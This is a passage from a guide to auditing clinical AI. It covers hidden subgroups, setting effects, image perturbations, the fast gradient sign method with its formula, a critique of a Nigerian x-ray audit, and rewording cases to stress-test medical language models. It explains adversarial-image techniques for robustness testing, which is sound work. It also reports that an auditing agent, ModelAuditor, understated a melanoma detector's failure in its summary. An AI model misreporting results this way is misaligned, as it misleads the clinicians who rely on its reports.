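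Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly describes patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. A hospital would want the model to find the untreated patients, because an untreated collapse can kill. The model's positive results were also less reliable for patients without a drain, with 60% correct, compared with 90% when a drain was visible.

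An auditor who reports figures like these should say which healthy films went into each comparison. If both comparisons had used the same healthy films, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77, about 0.91. The published AUC is 0.87, so the healthy films probably differed too.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the result using drain labels from a separate model. But not every detector has this weakness. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes one that did about as well on films without drains as on films with them, so auditors have to check each product.

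Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that models tend to do badly on groups that are rare, hard to see or poorly labelled, and on groups that lack a misleading clue such as the drain. In an earlier test of the Adelaide hip model on 643 fractures, sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones. On a set of bone and joint x-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", another model had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels marked only 60% of the joints with that disease as abnormal.

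### How automatic subgroup discovery works

Reviewing errors by eye is slow and depends on somebody noticing a pattern. Subgroup discovery uses software to sort cases into groups, so that the auditor can measure accuracy in each one. At the 2025 meeting of MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested a simplified version of a method called DOMINO. It works like this:

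1. A separate network turns each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar lists. The team used CLIP, a network trained on general images and text, and shortened the lists with a standard statistical method.
2. The audited model gives its predicted probabilities for the same images.
3. A clustering algorithm fits 15 groups, each with its own typical list and typical prediction.
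4. The algorithm assigns a fresh set of images to those groups, and the auditor measures accuracy in each.
5. Someone examines the worst groups and describes what their images have in common.

In the clustering step, the algorithm looks for the groups that make the data most probable. It tries to make this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here P(j) is the share of images in group j, zᵢ is the list of numbers for image i, and ŷᵢ is the audited model's prediction for it. The auditor chooses γ, which sets how much the predictions count. A higher γ widens the gaps in accuracy between groups, but beyond some point it puts dissimilar images in the same group. The team chose a value just below that point.

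Both datasets included detailed patient data, which the team withheld from the algorithm to imitate a hospital that lacks them, then used for comparison. On chest x-rays, the model's accuracy in detecting an enlarged heart was around 90% in most of the groups the algorithm discovered, but below 60% in some. No group based on the recorded patient data had an accuracy below 60%. On photographs of skin lesions, the model's accuracy was 5% in one discovered group of 738. Just 17 of those lesions were malignant, so the model must have wrongly flagged at least 680 benign ones.

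The skin groups matched the size and colour of the lesions well, but not the patients' sex. The chest x-ray groups did not match age, sex or ethnicity. Discovering groups therefore can't replace testing directly across age, sex and ethnicity.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the chest x-ray analysis in more detail. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across groups found by clustering and from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded data. The difference is partly due to the method. The clustering uses the model's predictions, so it can put the positive ones in a single group, which will then have high sensitivity and low specificity whatever its images show. The worst group fits this pattern, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%.

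In another, more informative group, which contained many men with a high body mass index, the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. But when the team replaced CLIP with a version trained on medical images, the link with body mass index disappeared and a group of older patients appeared instead. An auditor who uses only one helper network will therefore see only some of the possible groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that networks learn to ignore incidental variation in images, so clustering on their output may miss failures caused by that variation.

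The description in the final step can also be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of everyday photographs to 15 computer science students, who wrote down where they thought an object detector was failing. The team then tested each description on other photographs that fitted it, and counted it as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below average. The students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time for groups from DOMINO, 49% for groups from a second tool and 35% for groups of randomly chosen errors.

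Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct. These tools pick out images the model gets wrong, so every image in a group may show, say, a snowy scene even though the model handles most snowy scenes well. Radiologists might describe x-rays better than students described photographs, but they would still need to check their descriptions on new cases.

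### Separating the parts of a setting

A care setting combines equipment, staff, case mix (which diseases patients have and how severe they are) and referral path (how patients arrive there). Any of these could have differed when the Adelaide hip model was tested at Stanford, which is one reason the drop in sensitivity was hard to explain.

Site names can also make a difference in disease severity look like a difference between ethnic groups. Liu and colleagues reprint results for a retinal model whose AUC was 0.889 in the Singapore Malay Eye Study and 0.984 at the Royal Victoria Eye and Ear Hospital. The Malay study sampled the general population, while the hospital's patients had far more advanced disease, which is easier to recognise.

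To find out which part of a setting matters, the auditor has to vary one part and hold the others as steady as possible.

| Part of the setting | What to compare | What to hold steady |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Images of the same patients from two machines | Patients, staff and hospital |
| Staff | Images taken by new and experienced operators | Machine, hospital and type of patient |
| Case mix | Patients with different diagnoses or degrees of severity | Hospital, machine and referral path |
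| Referral path | Patients who came directly and patients whom another doctor sent | Hospital, machine and severity |

Few studies can do all of this. *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* (Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best attempts. It used 17,119 images from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. For each of 19 centres, the team trained a model on data from the other centres and tested it on the one left out. The results therefore show how well a way of training models works at new hospitals, rather than how well a single product performs.

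The team also had 33 expert and 33 less expert examiners assess the same images. This helps separate the effect of case mix from other differences between settings. If the model and the examiners both do worse at one centre, the cases there are probably harder. If only the model does worse, its training or the images are more likely to be the cause.

Overall, the models had a sensitivity of 84.9% and a specificity of 87.3%, compared with 82.4% and 82.7% for the experts. The team broke the results down in several ways, mainly using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct:

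- By centre, the models did better than both groups of examiners everywhere except Monza and Cagliari.
- By machine, they matched or beat the experts on all of the eight most common ultrasound systems.
- By diagnosis, they did better than the examiners except on serous borderline tumours, a type of growth between benign and cancerous.
- By age, their performance was stable, and they beat the examiners in every age group.

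Machines from one manufacturer, GE, produced 91.8% of the images. Every centre was a referral centre, and experienced examiners had scanned most of the patients. The study therefore gives good evidence about new hospitals and different tumours, but little about novices using cheap scanners in rural clinics.

Christiansen and colleagues did try one different case mix. Nearly all their patients had had surgery, so they also tested the model on 233 women in Stockholm whose doctors had only monitored their growths. Specificity was 92.7%, higher than in the main test. None of the women had cancer, so this test could not measure how many cancers the model would miss.

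When an auditor can't arrange a controlled comparison, matching similar patients can help. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* reports that a model predicting long-term opioid use after surgery performed substantially better in Black patients than in White patients, although Black patients made up less than 5% of the sample. Comparing patients with similar characteristics narrowed the gap, so part of it came from differences in case mix.

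### Four variables called language

An auditor needs to distinguish the language a patient speaks, their dialect, how well they read and write, and the language of the record the model receives, even if the dataset has only one column for language.

An audit that groups all Hausa-speaking patients together would mix two different problems. Suppose a farmer in northern Nigeria describes chest pain in Hausa to a nurse, who writes the note in English. A language model that processes the note receives no Hausa, so if it makes more mistakes with such patients, the nurse may have left something out, or the patients may differ in some other way. If the farmer's daughter types the same complaint into a chatbot in Hausa, the model's handling of the language, her dialect and her spelling directly affects the result.

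A patient's language can appear to affect a model that analyses only images. One of the chest x-ray groups that Bissoto and colleagues discovered had an unusually high proportion of patients who needed an interpreter. The model found 37% of the enlarged hearts in that group, compared with 47% overall. An x-ray doesn't show what language a patient speaks, so the need for an interpreter was probably linked to something visible in the images. The same group also had many patients with tubes and other support devices.

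### Small intersections, missing ethnicity and proxies

Combining two patient characteristics can reveal a problem less obvious from either one alone. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) studied a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Their software found the 10% of 60,998 hospital stays on which the model performed worst, then searched 91 features for simple rules to describe those patients. The model's AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.91 for patients with sepsis, but only 0.83 for the 306 patients with both sepsis and acute respiratory failure. Nine of the 13 groups it found where the model performed poorly were defined by two features.

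Testing every combination is impractical. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three makes of scanner give 120 combinations, so 2,400 test cases would provide only 20 per combination on average. If 10% of patients had the disease, only two of those 20 would have it. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by examining one characteristic at a time, but that would understate the trouble with sepsis. A better compromise is to choose two or three combinations in advance, each with a specific reason to expect trouble, and collect extra cases of those.

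Data on ethnicity are often missing. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review that found fewer than 4% of AI devices approved in the United States came with information on race or ethnicity. The best remedy is to ask patients, or at least a sample of them. If some records still lack this information, the auditor can report those patients as a separate group, since they may differ from the rest.

The alternative is to estimate the missing data. Li and colleagues predict unrecorded features from the image itself and use a small labelled set to correct the predictions. They tried this with features such as age, sex and image quality. Estimating ethnicity this way would be riskier, because wrong estimates mix the groups. Suppose there are two equally large ethnic groups, the model is 10 points less accurate in one of them, and the estimates are right for a random 80% of patients in each. A fifth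 of the patients in each estimated group then belong to the other group, and the measured gap shrinks to 6 points. An auditor without usable data should report that ethnicity is untested, which is different from finding no gap.

Some recorded variables are proxies for something else. *A Roadmap for Boosting Model Generalizability for Predicting Hospital Encounters for Asthma* proposes asking clinicians which subgroups matter to them and gives insurance type as an example. In the United States, insurance depends on age, income, disability and employment, and it can influence where a patient goes for care. If a model does worse for one insurance group, the auditor should report that as a difference between insurance groups, not as a finding about poverty. Comparing patients of similar age and severity at the same hospital would then help narrow down the cause. Sex can also be a proxy, as Bissoto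 and colleagues note that differences between men and women in chest x-ray results often come from support devices.

### Choosing a short list

One skin disease dataset has more than 2,000 diagnostic categories, and no test set could cover them all. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, suggest testing only the groups where the model is likely to do badly and a mistake would be dangerous. In their example, a rare, aggressive type makes up 5% of cancers, and a model could miss every case of it and still have a sensitivity of 95%.

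Before running the model, the auditor can write down what would happen to a patient in each candidate group if the model were wrong, and why it might be wrong more often in that group. The group might be rare in the training data, have unreliable labels or look unlike typical cases, or its images might come from a different machine. The auditor includes a group in the comparison only if both answers are convincing.

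An AI could plausibly miss degenerative joint disease, which is subtle and poorly labelled, but missing it rarely does urgent harm. Collapsed lungs that already have a drain are a low priority because doctors have treated them. Collapsed lungs without a drain are a higher priority because an AI could plausibly miss them and the harm could be urgent. If the test set has too few of these cases, the auditor should search for them specifically, since adding random chest x-rays would bring in very few.

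Age, sex and ethnicity should be reported whenever the data exist, because checking them takes little work. The auditor still needs to review the errors for groups missing from the list, as abnormal bones were in Adelaide. Any group the auditor finds this way should be considered for the next audit's list.

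## Altering images to test robustness

After choosing the models, cases and subgroups, an auditor can alter the images and measure how much accuracy the model loses. Some alterations imitate ordinary problems, such as a blurred film or an unfamiliar x-ray machine. Others are adversarial perturbations, which auditors compute from the model to cause errors. Gabriel and Yusuf tested only adversarial perturbations but drew a conclusion about ordinary alterations.

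### What makes an alteration valid

A natural perturbation imitates ordinary variation. It must leave the correct diagnosis unchanged, occur in practice, and have a strength the auditor can measure.

Altering an image can accidentally change what the correct diagnosis should be. Heavy blur, for example, can erase a hairline fracture from an x-ray. If the model then reports no fracture, the audit counts an error, even though a radiologist couldn't have seen the fracture either. Mirroring a chest x-ray leaves pneumonia visible but moves the heart to the wrong side, which is itself a rare abnormality. The best check is to have a clinician who doesn't know the correct diagnoses read a sample of images at each strength of alteration. If the clinician's accuracy also falls, the alteration has removed information needed for the diagnosis.

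To meet the second condition, the auditor needs some knowledge of the clinic. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of choosing test images in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. An auditor can limit how far an altered image may differ from the original and search for failures within that limit, or can start from a list of things that commonly go wrong. The researchers favour the second approach, because images found by the first may not resemble anything a scanner produces.

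Much of what goes wrong depends on the type of image. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, assembled 40 perturbations, 12 of them general and 28 specific to a type of imaging. These are some of the specific ones:

| Type of image | Artefacts to imitate |
|---|---|
| X-ray | Scattered radiation, wrong exposure, grid patterns |
| CT | Streaks from metal implants, false darkening towards the centre |
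| MRI | Uneven brightness, ghost copies of moving parts |
| Ultrasound | Shadows behind dense tissue, repeated echoes |
| Microscope slides | Differences in staining |
| Endoscopy | Reflections, bubbles |
| Retinal layer scans (OCT) | Shadows, blinks, poor focus |

Nine of the 15 perturbations that most degraded the performance of models for outlining organs and lesions were specific to medical images, so a standard set of blur, noise and brightness changes would have left them out.

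The strength of different kinds of perturbation is hard to compare. A brightness factor of 1.5 makes every pixel 50% brighter, but nobody can say how much blur would be equally strong. Cui and colleagues put all their perturbations on one scale using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how closely two images match in local brightness, contrast and structure, with identical images scoring 1. Their mildest level covers scores from 0.90 to 0.98 and their most severe from 0.50 to 0.59. A search program adjusts each perturbation until its score falls in the intended range.

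This makes results easier to compare, but SSIM measures how similar two images are without regard to the diagnosis. Rotating an x-ray by a few degrees can lower the score considerably because the edges no longer line up, though the rotation would hardly matter to a radiologist. A small smudge over a lung nodule barely changes the score but could hide a cancer. The auditor should therefore also report the original units and still have a clinician read a sample.

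### A protocol with several strengths

Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, tested models for chest x-rays and skin lesions by altering the test images step by step. Earlier researchers had run similar stress tests but mostly looked at overall performance, whereas Islam and colleagues also compared patient subgroups. An audit can follow the same pattern:

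1. Choose a few perturbations that suit the type of image and the clinic. Islam and colleagues used brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur and gamma correction, which lightens or darkens the middle greys most.
2. Fix several strengths for each, in both directions where possible. A film can be too dark or too bright, but blur only goes one way. Islam and colleagues used six levels.
3. Apply every perturbation at every strength to the same test cases, without changing the model or its operating point.
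4. Measure sensitivity, specificity and AUC at each strength, separately for each disease and each subgroup.
5. Plot the results against strength. The accuracy drop is performance on the original images minus performance on the altered versions.

If the same cases are used throughout, a drop in performance can't come from harder patients. Auditors need to test each alteration at several strengths, because a single strength may be too weak to have any effect or so strong that every model fails. Plotting performance against strength shows where performance starts to fall, and a hospital can compare that point with the quality of its own images.

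Islam and colleagues trained x-ray models on CheXpert, a public American collection, and tested them on 38,240 of its images and part of a second collection. Altering the images hardly changed the AUC in most cases, so an auditor who reported only the AUC would have called these models robust. But at a fixed threshold, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate often rose or fell together, as they did for the ten invented patients when machine B halved every score.

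The shifts were larger for some diseases than others and differed between patient groups, including Black patients, who made up 7% of the CheXpert patients. Islam and colleagues describe these differences from graphs, so they are worth investigating but have not been measured.

The type of network also affected robustness. DenseNet-121, an older design, was less stable than the newer vision transformer. Both had first been trained on a large set of everyday photographs. When Islam and colleagues skipped that stage, the vision transformer became much less robust, so robustness does not depend on design alone.

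Training on altered images also helped, particularly for DenseNet-121 when the test used the same kinds of alteration. A model trained on brightness changes may pass a brightness test but fail on other, equally ordinary alterations, so an auditor should ask the developer which alterations the training included.

A small drop in accuracy does not always mean a model is robust. Cui and colleagues found that on questions about medical images, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.0% correct to about 31%, while MedGemma lost only 3.1 points. They call MedGemma the most stable of the medical models, but they report no scores with the images removed, so MedGemma may have made little use of them.

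### Fitting the test to the clinic

ModelAuditor, the software agent from *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, first asks the user about scanners, image compression, lighting and patients. Two copies of a language model then debate which of 22 perturbations to use and how strong to make them. In one debate, a copy proposed heavy JPEG compression (the standard way to reduce the file size of photographs). The other objected that the user had described the images as similar in quality, and they settled on milder settings.

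ModelAuditor's developers tested it on a melanoma detector that had done extremely well in a 2020 competition. They told ModelAuditor that rural clinics would use the detector on smartphone photographs. Modest changes in brightness cut the detector's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, which means it missed 53% of melanomas instead of 41%. It also did worse on zoomed-out images. ModelAuditor's summary for the user understated the brightness problem, describing it as missing every third melanoma under typical clinic lighting. Because automated reports can contain errors like this, somebody needs to check them against the numbers they summarise.

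The developers then ran the detector on photographs from other sources, with uneven lighting, off-centre lesions and visible hair and clothing. Its AUC fell by more than 15%. This supports the general warning, but the photographs differed in so many ways that we can't tell how much of the loss came from lighting.

By default, ModelAuditor uses a 10% sample of the cases to save time, which limits subgroup testing. If a dataset has 4,000 cases and 5% belong to a subgroup, the sample will contain about 20 of them. The catalogue also includes some alterations that suit few diagnoses, such as erasing a random rectangle or inverting the brightest pixels, so a clinician should approve the final list of alterations.

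Many developers don't test their models this way. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many medical tasks. About 31% came with no robustness tests. The most common evidence of robustness, given for a third of the models, was similar performance on several datasets. This is weak evidence because people usually don't know how the datasets differ. Only 5.9% of the models had been tested on deliberately shifted data.

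Xian and colleagues propose a robustness specification, a written list of the conditions a model must handle for a particular task. Their example, for software that drafts MRI reports, includes scanners from the four leading manufacturers, common artefacts, and variations in contrast, cropping and resolution. The software may refuse an image that is too poor to read. An audit based on such a list needs a rule for scoring refusals, because the software should still read an image that is only slightly blurred.

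### Simple changes and real scanners

A model can pass brightness and blur tests and still perform poorly on images from a new scanner. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how well simple perturbations predict this drop in performance. They trained pneumonia detectors on x-rays from one manufacturer's machines and tested them on x-rays from another's, matching the patients by age group and diagnosis. They compared the real change in performance with the change each perturbation produced.

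When the new machines were made by Philips, performance dropped substantially, and all five simple perturbations underestimated the drop. When the manufacturers were reversed, performance improved on the new machines, which the simple perturbations also failed to predict. Across all these scanner tests, the correlation between predicted and real changes was only 0.30 for the best simple perturbation.

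Stammel and colleagues had more success with generated images. They trained a network on x-rays labelled with the machine that took them, so that it could redraw a patient's x-ray as if another machine had taken it, while largely preserving the anatomy. Changes in performance on the redrawn images had a correlation of 0.93 with the changes on real images. For grading breast density on mammograms, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 96% of comparisons but underestimated its size.

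This method needs many images from the new scanner, though they don't need diagnostic labels. It also makes the first condition harder to check, because a network that redraws a whole x-ray could remove a faint patch of pneumonia or add one. Stammel and colleagues leave evaluation by radiologists to future work. For most auditors, simple perturbations remain an easy way to find weaknesses. If a model passes them, the auditor still needs to test it on real images from the new scanner before calling it safe there.

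### Changes computed from the model

The best-known recipe for an adversarial perturbation is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

- x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and x_adv is the altered image.
- y is the correct diagnosis.
- θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.
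- J is the cost, which measures how wrong the model's output is for this image.
- ∇ₓ J is the gradient. For each pixel, it gives how quickly the cost would rise if that pixel became brighter.
- sign keeps only the direction, +1 if brightening the pixel raises the cost and −1 if darkening it does.
- ε (epsilon) is the strength, the amount by which each pixel changes.

The method makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever pushes the model closer to a mistake. Each change can be too small to see, but their effects on the model add up.

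A simple model might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. At a strength of 0.02, the gradient sign method changes each pixel by 0.02 in the direction that makes the effects add up, so the total shifts by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel becomes brighter or darker by 0.02, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 0.01 × 0.02 × √10,000 = 0.02. Both methods change every pixel by the same amount, but the gradient sign method typically shifts the total about 100 times as much.

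In this simple model, the ratio is the square root of the number of inputs. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar rule for more complicated models. Random noise has to be larger than the smallest harmful change by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, as long as the boundary between the model's answers is fairly flat. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, which gives a ratio of about 388.

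That figure is only a rough guide for a real network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial errors occur because networks behave too much like the simple model above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against this explanation, since the networks tested behaved less simply in the gradient sign direction than in random directions. The effect of a change still depends heavily on its direction as well as its size.

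### The Nigerian chest x-ray audit

Gabriel and Yusuf's audit tested language models on Nigerian Pidgin and used the gradient sign method in its image part. For the image part, they took a DenseNet121 already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on 600 chest x-rays, 200 each of COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. They then tested it on 150 different x-rays, 50 of each kind.

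On the original images the model was right 89.3% of the time. At a strength of 0.021, the weakest they tried, accuracy fell to 62.0%. At 0.3, the strongest, it was 34.7%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They also broke down the results at 0.021 by diagnosis:

| Correct diagnosis | Original images | Altered images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 100% | 72% | 28 |
| Other pneumonia | 90% | 70% | 20 |
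| Normal | 78% | 42% | 36 |

These figures average 61.3%, a difference of one image from the 62.0% in the main result. Accuracy fell most on normal x-rays, with the model labelling 24 of the 50 as other pneumonia. It also labelled 13 of the COVID-19 cases that way.

Gabriel and Yusuf then tried to restore the model's accuracy. They had the model vote on five flipped or slightly shifted copies of each image, which raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.7%. Smoothing the images with a mild blur lowered it to 34.7%. They also describe a third defence, brief extra training on altered images. They conclude that all three failed, but give no result for the extra training.

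The smoothing result is hard to interpret because the study did not smooth the original images for comparison. The computed change may have survived the blur, or the model may be unable to read blurred x-rays. If blur alone reduces the model to guessing, that matters more to a clinic than the adversarial result, because clinics see blurred x-rays every day.

### Why equal size does not mean equal effect

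From these results, Gabriel and Yusuf argue that clinical AI may already be failing in ordinary use. Their argument has three steps:

1. A computed change of at most 2.1% of the brightness range per pixel breaks the model.
2. Differences in scanner calibration, JPEG compression and faulty transmission change pixels by similar amounts.
3. Routine use may therefore already be dangerous.

The third step follows only if changes of equal size increase error equally, and the simple model above shows why they don't. A scanner's artefacts don't depend on the model's gradient, so they are extremely unlikely to push thousands of pixels in just the direction that raises the model's error. Gabriel and Yusuf cite other work for the size of routine artefacts and did not test the model on them.

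The obvious control was to add random noise of the same size. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, had already run it on two networks for the same three diagnoses. They computed a single pattern to add to every x-ray, using the gradient sign method as a building block, and compared it with random patterns of equal size. This table shows how often each pattern fooled the networks on 231 test images, with size measured by the largest change to any pixel:

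| Size of pattern | Network | Computed pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Small | 64.9% | 1.3% |
| 1% | Large | 77.1% | 3.5% |
| 2% | Small | 87.4% | 13.4% |
| 2% | Large | 85.7% | 19.9% |

The 2% patterns changed a pixel by up to about 4.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, close to the 5.4 steps that a strength of 0.021 implies. Random noise of that size fooled the larger network on about a fifth of the images, while the computed pattern fooled it more than four times as often. The Nigerian network is a different one, so these figures can't be carried over to it, but they suggest that most of its 27-point drop came from the direction of the change rather than its size.

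Random noise is also an imperfect substitute for routine artefacts. JPEG compression leaves blocky patterns, and a calibration error may brighten every pixel at once. Either could do more or less damage than random noise of the same size. The Adelaide hip model's sensitivity also collapsed at Stanford, which shows that moving to another hospital can be enough to break a good model. Gabriel and Yusuf's warning could therefore be right for some products, but an auditor would have to apply the actual artefacts to find out.

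Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested the same small models against both ordinary image damage and adversarial changes. Their main model detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.813 on original x-rays. It averaged 0.775 under noise, blur, compression, changes in brightness and contrast, and missing patches. Under adversarial changes made with the gradient sign method, at strengths from about 0.004 to 0.031, it averaged 0.282, which is worse than guessing. The model that performed best under ordinary damage was not the best under the strongest adversarial test. They conclude that neither test can replace the other.

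### How often a failure would happen

An adversarial test looks for a harmful change within a size limit. A clinic usually wants to know how often the changes it actually encounters would cause an error. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define a measure for this. In simplified form, it is

R(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y)

Here f is the model, x an image, y its correct diagnosis and δ an alteration drawn at random from a chosen range. If the model is right on 90 of 100 randomly blurred copies of an x-ray, the estimate of R for that x-ray is 0.9. Averaging these estimates over many patients gives the model's expected accuracy under that kind of blur.

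Natural changes to images can also severely degrade a model's performance. Zhang and colleagues tested a network that sorts microscope images of bowel tissue into nine types. Its accuracy was 90.7% on the original images, but its average R was 40% under motion blur and 66% under poor focus. A larger network was more accurate on the original images but hardly better under motion blur.

These percentages depend on the range of blur the researchers chose. An auditor who takes the range from a clinic's last thousand images can estimate how often blur would cause errors there. With an arbitrary range, the result is useful mainly for comparing models.

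### What the Nigerian experiment still shows

Gabriel and Yusuf say that accuracy in the Nigerian results fell steadily as the image alterations got stronger, but it was slightly higher at a strength of 0.043 (64.0%) than at 0.021 (62.0%). The difference is three images out of 150 and probably means nothing.

They also say they used the Wilson method for their 95% confidence intervals, but their interval for 62.0%, from 54.2% to 69.8%, matches the simpler normal formula. The Wilson method gives 54.0% to 69.4%, so the difference matters little in practice. It matters more that they report no uncertainty for the accuracy on the original images, where the Wilson interval runs from about 83% to 93%. Even so, a drop of 27 points is much too large to be explained by chance.

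The meaning of 0.021 is less certain. Before an image enters a network like this one, software usually normalises it by subtracting an average from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation, here about 0.225. Gabriel and Yusuf do not make clear whether the 0.021 applies to pixel values before or after this step. If before, each pixel changed by up to 2.1% of the brightness range, as they state, but if after, it changed by only up to about 0.5%, or roughly one brightness step in 255. The model would then be more fragile than they report, and their comparison with routine artefacts would rely on the wrong size of change.

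The audit also compared diagnoses but not patient subgroups, so it can't show whether the computed change harmed older patients more than younger ones, or women more than men.

The test shows that a DenseNet121 trained on a few hundred x-rays can lose more than a quarter of its accuracy to a change that Gabriel and Yusuf could not see. The worst-case accuracy is probably lower than 62.0%, because the gradient sign method takes a single step and methods that take several usually find more errors. This matters wherever somebody could tamper with images before they reach the model. An attacker might not need the model's weights, since Goodfellow and colleagues note that the same altered image often causes errors in several models.

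To learn about everyday use, Gabriel and Yusuf could run the model on copies of the same 150 x-rays altered with random noise, JPEG compression and mild blur. They ran the original experiment on a laptop, and these tests would need less computing because none requires a gradient.

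## Rewording and translating cases to test robustness

An auditor can test a language model by rewording a case. Two audits from 2026 did this and reached opposite conclusions. Gabriel and Yusuf found that two small models made more mistakes when cases were in Nigerian Pidgin than in standard English. Xia rewrote 400 records from a Shanghai hospital in several styles and concluded that a patient's way of speaking did not affect the diagnosis.

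### Six kinds of change

Suppose a 45-year-old man has had crushing chest pain for two hours. An auditor could change his account in at least six ways.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Translation | The same account in Hausa |
| Dialect | The same account in English, with regional words and grammar |
| Register | "I'm so scared, it's like something is crushing my chest" |
| Noise | "crushng chest pian", or an added remark about a lost insurance card |
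| Contradiction | The man insists his heart is fine, but his ECG is abnormal |
| Demographic details | "Woman" instead of "man" |

Translating a case, changing its dialect or register, or adding noise should not change the correct diagnosis. A contradiction adds information, so the auditor has to decide beforehand what a good doctor would conclude from it. Demographic details can also affect the correct diagnosis, because some diseases are more common in women or in older people. For *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues removed cases such as ovarian and prostate cancer before swapping patients' gender.

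Testers can easily combine several changes by accident. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested seven models on 240 invented cases, 40 for each of six kinds of change. In their example of a demographic swap, a 45-year-old male engineer who has had a crushing sensation in his chest for ten minutes becomes a 68-year-old female cleaner who mostly complains of itchy feet and mentions that her chest felt a bit tight. If a model picked out fewer facts from her account, the cause could be her sex, age, job, chatty style or milder symptom.

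Adding noise can also remove facts. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models with typing errors, words that sound alike and deleted words. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 conditions, and deleting words lowered it the most. But one of the paper's examples deletes "icterus" from a question about scleral icterus, a yellowing of the eyes, and no reader could answer that question properly. Deleting words is a reasonable way to test how a model handles missing information, but an auditor should report those results separately from the results for typing errors.

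Missing information and contradiction can also affect each other. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when the prompt assertively stated someone else's opinion. The model did well when given the full history, examination findings and test results.

### How to write equivalent versions

Xia's procedure is a good starting point, with some changes:

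1. List the clinical facts in each case. Xia recorded when the illness began, what brought it on, the main symptom, any associated symptoms and important negatives, such as the absence of fever.
2. Rewrite only the patient's account. Leave test results and examination findings exactly as they are.
3. Check every version against the list, and redo any version that adds, drops or changes a fact.
4. For a translation, have a second translator who has not seen the original translate the new version back. Differences between the original and the back-translation show where the meaning may have shifted.
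5. Ask clinicians who took no part in the rewriting to compare the versions. They should also say whether they would make the same diagnosis and treat the case as equally urgent.
6. Submit each version to the model several times.

Xia reports that the facts agreed in 100% of cases, but this was guaranteed because Xia rejected any version that failed the check. The figure also depends on how strict the check was. In one example, the list includes crushing pain behind the breastbone, while the patient with little education describes a heavy pressure in the chest. Most doctors would suspect a heart problem either way, but the second description is less precise about the location.

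Some styles are hard to separate from clinical content. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues told a small language model to add words such as "maybe" and "possibly" to make patients sound unsure. But saying that a patient "maybe" had a fever also makes the fever itself less certain. Anxious wording has a similar problem, since a sense of impending doom can be a symptom of a heart attack.

Length can also differ between versions. Xia's typical English case had 417 characters in the neutral style and 814 in the very polite one. If performance had been worse on the very polite version, the extra text could have been the reason. An auditor can check this by adding a neutral version padded to the same length with harmless filler.

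Xia uses "back-translated" for the translation from Chinese into English, and doesn't describe anyone translating the English back into Chinese. Clinicians compared the facts in the two languages, which would catch many of the mistakes a back-translation would. The dialect versions are less comparable between languages. The Chinese ones used dialect vocabulary, but Xia found no close English equivalent, so the English ones used colloquial phrases and incomplete sentences.

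Gabriel and Yusuf wrote each of their 20 cases in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English. They do not mention using a list of facts, back-translation or an independent check, so a mistake in a Pidgin version could look like a mistake by the model.

### Running the identical case again

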